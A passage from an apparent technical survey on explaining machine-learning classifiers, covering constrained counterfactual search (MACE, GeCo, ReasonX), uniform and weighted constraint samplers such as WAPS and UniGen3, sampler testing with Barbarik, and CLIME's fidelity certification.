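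The average rating was positive (4 or 5) for 73% of the images with the superpixel constraint and for 64% with the pixel constraint. LIME's explanations got a neutral 3 for 56% of the images, and the unconstrained ones were rated "very bad" for 44%. The superpixel version had the highest rating on 15 of the 30 images, the pixel version on 9, LIME on 5 and the unconstrained version on 1.

The comparison with the unconstrained version is more informative than the one with LIME, because only the constraint differs. LIME differs in several other ways, including its lack of access to the network's gradients. The ratings measure whether an explanation looked good to an expert, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have received a 5 even if the network had relied on the background of the photograph.

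Two other examples are better evidence that the explanations can be informative about the model. A forest trained on handwritten digits misclassified some 4s as 9s. Without constraints, the algorithm corrected the classification of one of them by changing 32 pixels, some far from the digit. When it could only erase pixels, it erased 13, 10 of them at the top. Averaged over all the 4s misclassified as 9s, the erased pixels also clustered at the top. The forest was evidently classifying 4s with closed tops as 9s, and the 4s that it classified correctly did have open tops. In the other example, Inception-v3 listed "bee" among its top five labels for many photographs of flowers without bees. The superpixel explanations highlighted the centers of the flowers, where bees often sit in the network's training images.

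### Exact search with a solver

Perturb-and-project cannot tell the user whether a nearer answer exists. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, present a method that can. MACE, as they call it, translates the classifier into a logical formula that is true for exactly the pairs of inputs and labels that the classifier produces. For a tree, the formula lists the tests on the path to each leaf, along with the leaf's label. For a network, each neuron contributes a piece. A common type of neuron outputs its input z if z is at least 0, and outputs 0 otherwise, which becomes

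$$(\text{out}=z\wedge z\ge 0)\ \vee\ (\text{out}=0\wedge z<0).$$

MACE also turns the user's constraints into formulas, along with the condition that the distance from the original input is at most δ. It joins all the formulas with AND and passes the result to an *SMT solver*, a SAT solver extended to handle arithmetic. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) therefore classes MACE as "constraint-centric".

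MACE uses binary search to find the smallest distance δ within which a counterfactual exists. Distances run from 0 to 1, so it starts with δ = 0.5. If the solver finds a counterfactual, MACE tries 0.25 next, and if the solver proves that there is none, MACE tries 0.75. Each call halves the remaining interval, so reaching a tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 calls, and 0.00001 takes 17. The distance to the counterfactual that MACE returns exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most the tolerance, and MACE also gives a distance below which the solver has proved that no counterfactual exists.

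Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people from each of three datasets, covering income (the Adult census data), credit and pretrial bail. MACE always found a counterfactual with valid feature values. On the Adult data, a competing method for tree models never did, even after the researchers modified it to help, and a competing method for linear models did for at most 18% of people. Another competing method picked the nearest real record with the other label. When the competing methods did find a counterfactual, MACE's was closer to the original input by an average of 70.2% on the Adult data, 75.4% on the credit data and 21.1% on the bail data.

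The tolerance can greatly affect how close the answers are. For a decision tree trained on the credit data, with distance measured as total change, MACE's answers were 66% closer than the nearest real record at a tolerance of 0.001 and 96% closer at 0.00001. Many people were evidently so near the decision boundary that an error of 0.001 was large compared with their distance from it.

In another experiment, adding a constraint revealed something about the classifier. For a random forest trained on the Adult data, many counterfactuals changed the person's age, and a substantial portion made the person younger. Karimi and colleagues took the people whose nearest counterfactual changed their age and searched again with age fixed:

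| Measure of distance | People whose nearest counterfactual changes age | Average increase in distance with age fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Total change | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Measured by total change, the nearest permitted input that changed the decision was on average twice as far away for these people once age was fixed. Karimi and colleagues take this as a sign that the forest depends strongly on age. The evidence would be weaker from a system without a distance guarantee, because the longer distance might only mean that the search with age fixed had missed a closer input.

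MACE is called "model-agnostic" because it accepts many kinds of model, but it needs each model written out as a program, so it cannot explain a black box. It can also be slow. Karimi and colleagues note that its running time depends directly on the solver, and they leave larger models to future work. In a later comparison published with GeCo, a competing system, MACE took an average of 30 minutes to explain one decision of a random forest.

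### Searching with queries alone

GeCo (2021) only needs to query the classifier. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best candidates in a population. The user writes constraints as if-then rules that compare the counterfactual with the original input. For example, age may not decrease, and if education increases, age must increase by more than four years. The user can also group related features, such as education and income, so that GeCo uses only combinations of values that occur in the data.

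GeCo starts from the original input, makes copies that each change one feature or group, and queries the classifier on all of them. It then scores each candidate, and lower scores are better. The score of a counterfactual, meaning a candidate with the wanted label, is its distance from the original. Any other candidate's score is its distance plus 1, plus a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's output moves toward the wanted label. Distances never exceed 1, so every counterfactual ranks ahead of every other candidate. GeCo keeps the best 100, changes one more feature in each, merges pairs that changed different features, and repeats. It stops when the top five are all counterfactuals and no new candidate displaces them.

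If a change breaks a rule, GeCo repairs the candidate instead of discarding it. For example, when it gives a 22-year-old more education, it also raises the age above 26. Simple rules, such as a fixed gender, speed up the search because they leave fewer values to try. They made it 19% faster on the Adult data and 32% faster on credit data.

On 5,000 cases from each of these datasets, with a single decision tree as the classifier, GeCo took under 0.3 seconds per case on average and was about 20 times faster than MACE. Its answers were also slightly closer to the original inputs. For one woman in the Adult data, GeCo raised capital gains from zero to $4,787, whereas MACE raised them to $4,826 and added a capital loss of $20. The difference is consistent with MACE's guarantee, because MACE ran with a tolerance of 0.001 and its extra changes amount to less than that on its distance scale.

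GeCo comes with no guarantee. Its developers tested it on artificial classifiers with known nearest counterfactuals, and it always found a valid answer close to the best one, even when 12 features had to change. But those classifiers were simple lists of threshold conditions. A real classifier might change its label on only one input in a million, and a method that relies on queries alone cannot rule this out without trying every input.

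The number of queries is also large. GeCo examined about 15,000 candidates per explanation on the Adult data and 63,000 on a larger insurance dataset. The queries are fast when the classifier runs on the same machine, but at 10 milliseconds each, 15,000 of them take two and a half minutes. GeCo can reduce the time by computing parts of the classifier in advance, but this requires the classifier's code.

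### Exact answers about a decision tree

*ReasonX* searches exactly, as MACE does, but only on decision trees. It treats each leaf as a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's constraints, and drops every leaf where no input satisfies them all. In each remaining leaf, it finds the nearest input by *mixed-integer linear programming*, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities when some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the whole-number variables represent categories. It reports one answer per leaf, and the nearest of these is the nearest for the whole tree.

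In one example, a tree trained on half of the Adult data assigns a 61-year-old man to the lower income class. The user keeps race, sex and type of employer fixed, and does not allow age or education to decrease. Under these constraints, only two leaves give the higher income class. One requires a capital gain above $5,119 and no higher than $5,316.50, and the other requires more than $7,073.50. The nearest counterfactual has a capital gain of $5,119.01. The user sets the extra cent as a margin, because there is no smallest number above 5,119. The full ranges are more useful here than the single answer, since a gain of $6,000 falls between them and would not change the decision.

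The example also shows how fragile a nearest counterfactual can be. A second tree, trained on the other half of the data, has its lower limit at $5,095.50. Its nearest counterfactual, $5,095.51, does not change the first tree's decision. The user can prevent this by requiring a counterfactual that works for both trees, which brings the limit back to $5,119.

To explain a black box, the user first has to train a tree on the classifier's outputs. The answers are then exact for this surrogate tree but may be wrong about the classifier. In experiments on five datasets, the black box was an XGBoost model, which combines many trees, and the surrogate trees were at most three levels deep. Surrogates for the whole model agreed with it on 76.7% to 98.3% of inputs, and surrogates trained only on inputs near the case being explained agreed on 87.4% to 99.4%. Even a faithful local surrogate can fail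 to give an answer. On a German credit dataset, the local trees agreed with the model on 95.2% of inputs but gave a counterfactual in only 65% of cases, because the inputs used to train them sometimes did not reach the decision boundary.

Average fidelity probably overstates how reliable these counterfactuals are. The nearest counterfactual lies just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so a small error in the boundary's position can make it wrong. If the tree's threshold is $5,119 and the classifier's is $5,200, the two disagree about very few people, but the tree's counterfactual of $5,119.01 doesn't change the classifier's decision. Querying the classifier once on the counterfactual reveals this mistake. When the answer is a range, the tool can estimate its fidelity by querying the classifier on 10,000 random inputs from the range, if the categories are fixed and the other features have limits.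 Neither check can show that the classifier has no nearer counterfactual.

The search is fast. On the Adult data, with surrogate trees of three to five levels, *ReasonX* took about 0.05 to 0.29 seconds per case when minimizing total change and 0.16 to 2.1 seconds when minimizing the largest change, excluding the time to train the tree. It found an answer in 96% of cases. DiCE, a method that searches among synthetic inputs, always found one and took 0.4 to 2 seconds. The counterfactuals from *ReasonX* were much closer to the original inputs, with an average total change of at most 0.067, compared with at least 0.53 for DiCE. However, this comparison favors *ReasonX* because its counterfactuals only had to change the surrogate's label.

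Another of its experiments used surrogates to estimate what share of 1,000 people would get a different prediction from an XGBoost model if only their recorded sex changed. The estimate varied with the surrogate, from 6.9% with three levels to 5.2% with four and 4.8% with five. The constraint leaves only one alternative record per person, so 1,000 extra queries to the XGBoost model would have given the exact figure without a surrogate.

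## Drawing random inputs that satisfy a logical constraint

Describing how a classifier behaves throughout a region takes many inputs, whereas a counterfactual search needs to find only one. Most regions are too large to query in full, so a black-box method fits its surrogate to a random sample of the region and uses a second sample to estimate how often the surrogate matches the classifier. If the samples overrepresent one part of the region, the surrogate and the accuracy estimate will mostly describe that part.

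### Rejection sampling

The simplest sampler, *rejection sampling*, draws inputs at random until one satisfies the constraint φ. If each draw satisfies φ with probability p, the sampler needs 1/p draws on average per accepted input. In the student example, five of the eight combinations satisfy the rule, so p is 5/8 and the average is 1.6 draws. Rejected draws use no classifier queries, because checking φ doesn't involve the classifier. If every combination is equally likely on each draw, every acceptable combination is equally likely to be returned.

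The weakness of this method is that the acceptance rate p can shrink exponentially as rules are added. Only (5/8)²⁰ of draws, about 1 in 12,089, satisfy twenty independent copies of the student rule, which have 60 features in all. A program that makes a million draws a second still finds a valid input about every 12 milliseconds. With sixty copies, the rate falls to about 1 in 1.8 trillion, and the same program needs about 20 days on average to find each valid input.

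In *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator*, Ziat and Pépin (2026) measured this decline on sorted lists of numbers. In two seconds, a standard rejection sampler produced 1.1 million sorted lists of length 4, about 2,200 of length 8, and none of length 12. Their own sampler, which uses a constraint solver, produced fewer lists of length 4 (about 621,000) but more of length 8 (about 77,000) and length 12 (about 12,000).

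### Why a fair coin gives a biased sample

A program could avoid rejections by choosing one feature at a time and never making a choice that breaks the rule. Suppose it flips a coin to decide whether the person is a student. If the coin lands heads, only one record satisfies the rule, an unmarried student under 35. If it lands tails, four records do, and the program picks one of them with equal probability. The student record then has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/8, instead of 1/5 for all five. The classifier in the example outputs "yes" for 40% of the region but for 62.5% of the records drawn this way.

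To remove the bias, the program has to choose "student" with probability 1/5, because one of the five solutions describes a student. In general, it has to count the solutions that each possible choice leaves. Counting the solutions of a formula is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting is hard even when every clause has two variables, as in the student rule, although finding one solution is then easy.

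Write #φ for the number of solutions of φ. A sampler is *uniform* if, for every solution s,

$$\Pr[\text{output}=s]=\frac{1}{\#\varphi}.$$

It is *almost uniform* with tolerance ε if, for every solution s,

$$\frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)\,\#\varphi}\;\le\;\Pr[\text{output}=s]\;\le\;\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\#\varphi}.$$

A large ε allows a lot of bias. The coin-flip sampler counts as almost uniform at ε = 1.5, because 1/2 is exactly at the upper limit of 2.5 times 1/5, and 1/8 is well above the lower limit. CLIME, the constrained version of LIME, lets the user set ε. It uses a uniform sampler, WAPS, when ε is 0 and can use an almost-uniform one, UniGen3, otherwise.

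### Counting with a circuit

WAPS, a sampler from 2019, first rewrites the formula in a form that makes counting easy. Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, in *WAPS*, use a circuit called a *d-DNNF*, built from AND nodes, OR nodes and single features or their negations. The branches of an AND node never share a feature, so the number of solutions at the node is the product of the numbers at its branches. The branches of an OR node never share a solution, so their numbers add up. For the student rule, the circuit is

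$$(\text{student}\wedge\neg\text{married}\wedge\text{under 35})\;\vee\;\bigl(\neg\text{student}\wedge(\text{married}\vee\neg\text{married})\wedge(\text{under 35}\vee\neg\text{under 35})\bigr).$$

WAPS first counts solutions from the bottom of the circuit up, giving each single feature a count of 1. The left branch has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 solution and the right branch has 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, so the whole circuit has 5. WAPS then samples from the top down. At each OR node it picks one branch with probability proportional to the branch's count, and at each AND node it follows every branch. It therefore draws the one record on the left with probability 1/5 and each of the four on the right with probability 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/5.

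Sampling is no harder with twenty copies of the rule, because the copies share no features and a single AND node joins their twenty small circuits. The top node counts 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) valid inputs, and one pass down the circuit draws one of them uniformly at random, with no rejections.

Building the circuit is the hard part. The compiler picks a feature, sets it to true and then to false, and works out the consequences of each choice. It splits what remains of the formula into parts that share no features, handles each part separately, and stores the results in case the same part comes up again. When the formula doesn't split well, the circuit can become very large. Counting the formula's solutions takes only linear time once the circuit exists, so some formulas must be slow to compile unless every #P problem is easy.

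Formulas often contain helper variables, such as running counts that shorten the encoding of a limit on the number of words. If a helper variable can take two values for one record and only one for another, sampling the full formula uniformly makes the first record twice as likely as the second. WAPS avoids this by branching only on the features being sampled. When none are left, it calls a SAT solver to check whether some setting of the helper variables satisfies the formula.

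Gupta and colleagues ran WAPS on 773 formulas from hardware, software and probabilistic reasoning, with a limit of 1,800 seconds for 1,000 samples. It finished on 588 of them. WAPS usually spends most of its time compiling the formula, so drawing more samples adds little time. For one formula with 11,511 variables, 1,000 samples took 15.8 seconds and 10,000 took 18.4 seconds.

A user who wants to narrow the region can often keep the same circuit. To sample only people aged 35 or over, WAPS gives "under 35" a count of 0 and repeats the upward pass. The student branch's count drops to 0 and the other branch's to 2. This works for any constraint that fixes the values of individual features, such as "never contacted before" in the bank example. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) also relies on this kind of reuse to answer repeated queries about parts of a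 solution set. A new rule that relates features to each other generally requires a new circuit.

### Cutting the region into cells

*Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving* (Soos, Gocht and Meel, 2020) describes UniGen3, a sampler that avoids counting the solutions exactly. It divides the solutions into many small *cells*, picks one cell at random, lists every solution in it, and returns one of them at random.

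The cuts are *XOR constraints*. To make one, UniGen3 selects each variable with probability 1/2, then requires the number of true variables among those selected to be odd or even, chosen at random. Each constraint keeps about half of the solutions, so m constraints divide them into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size without UniGen3 needing to locate the solutions.

In the student example, suppose the XOR constraint includes "student" and "under 35". Three of the five records have an even number of these values true (the student and the two people who are 35 or over), and the other two have an odd number. Each cell is chosen with probability 1/2, so a record in the larger cell is drawn with probability 1/6 and one in the smaller cell with probability 1/4. The imbalance matters much less with many solutions and random constraints. For twenty copies of the rule, 40 XOR constraints leave an average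 of 87 solutions per cell, and a typical cell differs from that by about nine.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of solutions with ApproxMC, a counter that also uses XOR constraints.
2. Use the estimate to choose a likely value of m.
3. Add m random XOR constraints to the formula and have a SAT solver list the solutions, stopping at a fixed limit. If the cell is too large or too small, try a neighboring value of m.
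4. Return a random solution from the list.

The SAT solver takes more than 99% of the running time, because XOR constraints are hard for it to handle. With 60 variables, an average XOR constraint includes 30 of them, and writing it directly would take 2²⁹, or about 537 million, clauses. Soos and colleagues keep the XOR constraints as rows of a matrix alongside the ordinary clauses, so that the solver can also apply Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Using fewer variables in each XOR constraint also helps. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014), which introduced UniGen, observes that these constraints need only involve a set of variables that determines all the others. In the bank example, "never contacted", "time undefined" and "outcome unknown" are always equal, so one of the three is enough.

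Soos and colleagues tested UniGen3 on 1,896 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, and it finished on 1,063. The table shows some of the published times for both samplers:

| Sampler | Variables | Clauses | Samples | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPS | 11,511 | 41,411 | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| WAPS | 120 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,465 |
| UniGen3 | 377,545 | 1,517,574 | 500 | 634 |
| UniGen3 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 4,898 |

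A formula's size is a poor guide to how long sampling takes. In the table, WAPS took almost a hundred times as long on a formula with 120 variables as on one with 11,511. A user therefore cannot tell from the length of a constraint whether sampling will take seconds or hours. Because the formulas differ, the table cannot show which sampler is faster.

The tests used ε = 16, which allows one solution to be 17² = 289 times as likely as another. The actual samples seem to be much closer to uniform than that. On a formula with 16,384 solutions, Soos and colleagues drew about four million samples from UniGen3 and four million from a perfectly uniform sampler. The KL divergence between the two sets, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0040. Two sets of this size from the same perfect sampler would differ by about 0.0041 through chance alone, so UniGen3 had no visible bias on this formula.

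### Faster samplers without a proof

Many users give up the guarantee for speed. In *Designing Samplers is Easy*, Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) built CMSGen, a fast sampler without this guarantee, from an ordinary SAT solver. It picks an unset variable at random, sets it to true or false with equal probability, and fills in every value that this choice forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it learns a new clause and backs up. It restarts after every 100 contradictions and returns the first complete solution it finds.

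On the student rule, this procedure returns the student record with probability 7/24, or 29%, and the unmarried non-student under 35 with probability 1/8. It is less biased than the coin-flip sampler because it settles student status first only a third of the time. The two errors nearly cancel in the share of "yes" labels, which is 41.7% instead of 40%. But the bias compounds in larger formulas. With twenty copies of the rule, the combination that has a student in every copy comes up about 1,900 times as often as it should. This might hardly affect a surrogate that uses a few features at a time, but an estimate that depends on rare combinations could be badly wrong.

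Golia and colleagues acknowledge that CMSGen would sample poorly on some formulas, and that nobody can yet analyze which ones because SAT solvers are not well enough understood. They found it considerably faster than UniGen3, and it always returns valid solutions. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) notes that QuickSampler, another fast sampler, can return assignments that violate the formula, so the user has to check them afterward.

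*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) describes GPAP-S, the fastest recent sampler, which runs the same kind of procedure on a graphics processor. It makes thousands of random attempts at once and discards any that reach a contradiction. On circuit formulas with up to 1.1 million clauses, it was on average 83 to 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen, depending on the group of formulas, or 31 to 494 times as fast with preparation included. It was slower on five formulas where at most 0.41% of attempts succeeded, because unlike CMSGen it does not learn from contradictions.

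Explaining a classifier often doesn't require this speed. A classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per query can label only 100 inputs a second. CMSGen averaged between 194 and 11,000 samples a second on the same groups of formulas (counting only those it could sample), so the classifier would usually have been the bottleneck. A faster sampler matters more when the classifier is fast or when CMSGen returns no samples, as happened on some of the circuits.

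### Testing a sampler

A sampler without a proof of uniformity can only be checked by testing its samples. Counting how often each solution appears works for 16,384 solutions but not for the much larger sets that arise in practice. Chakraborty and Meel (2019) point out in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* that any test based on samples alone needs a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of solutions. For 2⁵⁰ solutions, a common size, that is at least tens of millions of samples.

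Their test, Barbarik, instead reduces the problem to a choice between two solutions. It draws one solution from the sampler under test and another from a trusted uniform sampler. It then builds a new formula that allows only these two, with extra variables that give each of them the same number of complete solutions. It runs the sampler under test on this formula many times and rejects the sampler if one of the two comes up much too often. In the first step, a biased sampler tends to supply a solution that it draws too often, so the comparison should reveal the bias. The number of samples depends on the strictness of the test but not on the number of solutions.

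Barbarik rejected QuickSampler and a second sampler without guarantees, and accepted UniGen2, the predecessor of UniGen3. Earlier statistical tests had not distinguished these three samplers. Barbarik later accepted UniGen3 on all 35 formulas tested, CMSGen on all 50, and GPAP-S on all 65.

These acceptances are weaker evidence than they may seem, partly because of the settings. Barbarik measures a sampler's distance from uniform as

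$$\sum_{s}\left|\Pr[\text{output}=s]-\frac{1}{\#\varphi}\right|,$$

which runs from 0 to almost 2. For CMSGen and GPAP-S, the researchers set the test to reject samplers at a distance of 1.8 or more. The coin-flip sampler is at a distance of only 0.6. Even a sampler that never returned 85% of the solutions, and drew evenly from the rest, would be at 1.7. Barbarik might well reject it, but the guarantee would not cover it.

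The test also assumes that the sampler treats the two solutions in the new formula as it did in the original. The coin-flip sampler violates this assumption. If exactly one of the two records is a student, a fair coin chooses evenly between them, and if neither is a student, the sampler also picks evenly. It therefore passes the test even though it is clearly biased on the original rule. Chakraborty and Meel try to make the new formula resemble the original so that samplers will behave alike on both. But CMSGen also relies on fair coin flips, so it may have passed some of its tests for the same reason.

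### Constraints on numbers

The samplers described so far need Boolean formulas, so the user has to divide ages and incomes into bins. *CSB* (2026) instead translates constraints on whole numbers with a fixed number of bits into Boolean formulas exactly. It writes each number in binary, turns the arithmetic into clauses, passes them to UniGen or CMSGen, and converts the solution back. Samplers that work on numerical constraints more directly have received much less attention than SAT samplers, according to *Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions* (2025), which presents a sampler for software testing. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) covers linear constraints on whole numbers, but it aims for diversity rather than uniformity, and a set of solutions chosen to be far apart will contain too many extreme ones.

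For mixtures of numerical and Boolean constraints, Ziat and Pépin's sampler, GeGen, is uniform by construction. It covers the region that satisfies the constraints with non-overlapping boxes, some entirely inside the region and others straddling its edge. GeGen picks a box with probability proportional to its volume and draws a point uniformly from it. If the box straddles the edge, GeGen checks the point against the constraints and starts again if it fails. The average number of draws per accepted point is the total volume of the boxes divided by the volume of the region.

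Suppose monthly repayments must be at most a third of income, with incomes up to 6,000 and repayments up to 2,000. The region that satisfies this rule is half of the rectangle formed by the two ranges, so plain rejection sampling accepts half of its draws. Halving both ranges gives four boxes. The box with low incomes and high repayments lies outside the region, so GeGen drops it. The other three cover 3/4 of the rectangle, which raises the acceptance rate to 2/3. Halving the ranges again raises it to 4/5. GeGen refines the boxes as it samples, so it spends little time on solving if the user wants only a few inputs.

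In tests on lists, polygons and matrices, GeGen still produced samples when rejection sampling found none. For one type of matrix with 16 entries and 76 constraints, it produced 158 samples in two seconds. The largest problem had 25 variables, far fewer than the Boolean samplers handle, and none of the tests used records that mix numbers and categories, as census data does. GeGen would suit a table with a few related quantities, but its performance on one with many columns is unknown.

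### Weighted sampling

A user may want some inputs to appear more often than others. In *weighted* sampling, each value of each feature gets a weight W, the weight of an input is the product of the weights of its values, and the sampler returns each solution with probability

$$\Pr[\text{output}=s]=\frac{W(s)}{\sum_{t\,\models\,\varphi}W(t)},$$

where the sum covers all solutions t of φ. Uniform sampling is the case in which every weight is equal.

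To handle weights, WAPS starts the upward pass with the weights instead of 1s and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. In a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, it finished on 606 of the 773 formulas with weights, and KUS, its predecessor for uniform sampling, finished on 602. *INC* (2023) introduced a sampler that uses a different kind of circuit and needs one pass instead of the two that WAPS needs.

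Samplers that cut the region into cells have much more difficulty with weights. XOR constraints even out the number of solutions per cell, but two cells with the same number can have very different total weights if a few solutions are much heavier than the rest. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to weights, but its sampler, WeightGen, finished on only 24 of the 773 formulas, while UniGen2 finished on 208 without weights. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty) extended Barbarik to test weighted samplers too.

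Choosing the weights is difficult because the constraint changes how often each value is sampled. Suppose that 10% of a bank's clients are students, 50% are married and 30% are under 35, and the user enters these shares as weights. The only student record the rule allows, unmarried and under 35, has weight 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, and the four non-student records have a total weight of 0.9. The sampler therefore returns a student only 1.6% of the time, because the rule excludes students who are married or 35 or older, who hold 85% of the weight on students, but excludes no non-students. To get students 10% of the time, the user would have to raise the student weight to about 0.43.

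The weights also treat features as independent except where the constraints link them. Among non-students, the sampler makes people under 35 as likely to be married as older people, which is false of most populations. The user can correct a single pair by adding a helper variable that is true when a person is married and under 35, and giving it its own weight. But a wide table can have thousands of pairs, and larger groups of features may also be related.

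### The region is not the population

Uniform sampling gives every permitted combination the same chance of being drawn, however many real people it describes. In the student example, a fifth of the sample consists of students even if the bank has only a handful of student clients. The proportion also depends on how the user encodes the features. If the user splits "under 35" into "under 25" and "25 to 34", the region has eight records, two of which are students, so their share rises from a fifth to a quarter even though the bank's clients are the same.

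With many features, a uniform sample can contain very few inputs that resemble real ones. For example, in a medical dataset with 20 independent conditions, each affecting 5% of patients, about 98% of patients would have at most three conditions. But only 0.13% of the 1,048,576 possible combinations have so few, and the average combination has ten. A surrogate fitted to a uniform sample would therefore describe how the classifier treats very rare patients with many conditions. Integrity constraints would not exclude these patients, because having ten conditions is possible. A user-defined constraint such as "at most three conditions" would exclude them, although 84% of the sample would still have exactly three.

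MUSE avoids this problem by querying only real records, but a narrow region may contain too few of them. A sampler can still draw enough inputs from such a region, but they will include unusual people as well as typical ones.

Whether to sample permitted inputs uniformly or in realistic proportions depends on the question. Someone checking whether a loan classifier ever uses marital status improperly may want a chance of drawing every permitted combination, including rare ones. Someone who wants to know why the bank rejects most of its young applicants needs inputs that roughly match the mix of young people who apply. A surrogate that is right for 90% of permitted combinations could be wrong for most of those applicants.

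## Fitting a surrogate and certifying how well it matches the classifier

After sampling the region, a method can fit a surrogate to the classifier's outputs there. Fitting always returns a surrogate, even when no simple model resembles the classifier, so the user also needs to know how often the surrogate and the classifier agree. CLIME, the constrained version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues, fits the surrogate and measures this agreement using only queries to the classifier.

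### Sampling, querying and fitting

CLIME changes only the first step of LIME, which creates perturbed rows by turning switches off at random. CLIME instead takes a Boolean formula φ over the switches and uses a sampler to draw N rows that satisfy it. Like LIME, it then converts each row z′ back into an ordinary input z, queries the classifier, and fits a linear model with at most K features, giving nearby inputs more weight.

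The constraint affects the surrogate only through the sample. If φ fixes a feature, that feature has the same value in every row, so it adds nothing to the regression. Because sampling and fitting are separate, a user who finds a linear model too crude can fit a decision tree to the same rows.

### Measuring fidelity over a region

Let U be the set of rows that satisfy φ. The classifier's label for an input is "yes" if its probability is at least 0.5, and the surrogate's label follows from its own output. *Fidelity* is the share of the region on which the two labels match:

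$$\rho=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{z'\in U}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{label}_f(z)=\text{label}_g(z')\bigr].$$

In the student example, the classifier outputs "yes" for unmarried people under 35. A surrogate that outputs "yes" for everyone under 35 is wrong only for married people under 35. They account for two of the eight possible inputs, so the surrogate's fidelity over all inputs is 6/8. The student rule excludes one of those two inputs, the married student, which raises fidelity to 4/5. Adding the constraint "unmarried" excludes the other and raises fidelity to 3/3. Fidelity changes even though the classifier and surrogate stay the same, so a fidelity score means little without the region it was computed over.

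A real region may have too many inputs to query, so CLIME estimates ρ with ρ̂, the share of inputs in a random sample on which the labels match. A small sample can mislead. For example, a surrogate with a true fidelity of 0.8 has an 11% chance of matching the classifier on all of ten random inputs. The sample must also be new, because the surrogate was already fitted to the old one.

Shrotri and colleagues aim for the guarantee

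$$\Pr\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\rho\le\hat\rho\le(1+\varepsilon)\rho\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The tolerance ε is relative to ρ, which is awkward when fidelity is high. With ε = 0.1 and a true fidelity of 0.98, any estimate of 0.882 or higher is acceptable, so a surrogate that is wrong on 2% of the region could appear to be wrong on almost 12%. To reliably tell a fidelity of 0.90 from one of 0.98, the user needs an ε of about 0.04.

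### Stopping early when fidelity is low

A relative tolerance is also expensive when ρ is small, because the permitted error shrinks with it. But nobody needs to know whether a useless surrogate has a fidelity of 0.05 or 0.01. CLIME therefore starts with a cheap check against a threshold γ, set by the user. It draws N inputs and reports failure if the labels match on a share of γ or less. The sample size is

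$$N=\frac{1}{2\nu^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},\qquad \nu=\min\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2},\ \frac{\varepsilon-\gamma\varepsilon/2}{1+\varepsilon/2}\right).$$

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the check should fail surrogates with a fidelity of 0.4 or less (γ − ε) and pass those with 0.6 or more (γ + ε). CLIME runs the sampler with a tolerance of ε/2, so any bias in the sampler can multiply or divide the measured share by at most 1.05. A true fidelity of 0.4 can then look like 0.42, which is 0.08 below the threshold γ, and a true fidelity of 0.6 can look like 0.571, which is 0.071 above it. These margins are the two expressions in the formula for ν, and the smaller one determines the sample size.

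Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, gives the number of queries N. The
probability that the sample average differs from the true average by at least ν in a given direction is at most e^(−2Nν²). Setting this equal to δ gives N = ln 20 / (2 × 0.0714²) ≈ 293.6, so the check takes 294 queries. CLIME reports failure if the labels match on 147 of them or fewer.

With these settings, a failure report lets the user conclude with 95% confidence only that the fidelity is below 0.6. A comment in the published pseudocode equates failure with a fidelity of at most γ − ε, but a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.45 or 0.5 will also fail much of the time.

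### Estimating fidelity when it is high enough

If the surrogate passes, CLIME estimates its fidelity with an adapted version of an algorithm that Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross published in 2000. The number of samples needed depends on ρ, which is the unknown quantity, so the algorithm works it out along the way. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, sets out its three stages:

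1. Get a rough estimate of the average, within a relative error of √ε or one half, whichever is smaller.
2. Use it to decide how many pairs of new samples to draw, and estimate the variance from the differences within pairs.
3. Use both estimates to decide how many further samples to draw, and return their average.

CLIME's samples may be slightly non-uniform, and the original algorithm does not account for this. Shrotri and colleagues run their version with two tolerances of 0.4ε each, presumably one for the sampler's bias and one for chance. With ε = 0.1, each tolerance is 0.04, and the combined error stays within 10%.

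The table gives the approximate number of queries that stages 2 and 3 of the original algorithm need, with a tolerance of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, if the earlier estimates are exactly right. Stage 1 adds a smaller number of queries.

| True fidelity | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,900 |
| 0.60 | 19,800 |
| 0.05 | 509,000 |

At 10 milliseconds per query, certifying a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.9 takes about 50 seconds. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.05 would take almost an hour and a half without the threshold check, but the check usually rejects it within three seconds.

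Theorem 1 of Shrotri and colleagues combines the two parts. If ρ ≤ γ − ε, the procedure reports failure with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ ≥ γ + ε, then with high probability it returns an estimate that satisfies the guarantee above. Between these values, either outcome is possible. For a good surrogate, both the check and the estimate can go wrong, so the overall chance of a wrong result may be as high as 2δ.

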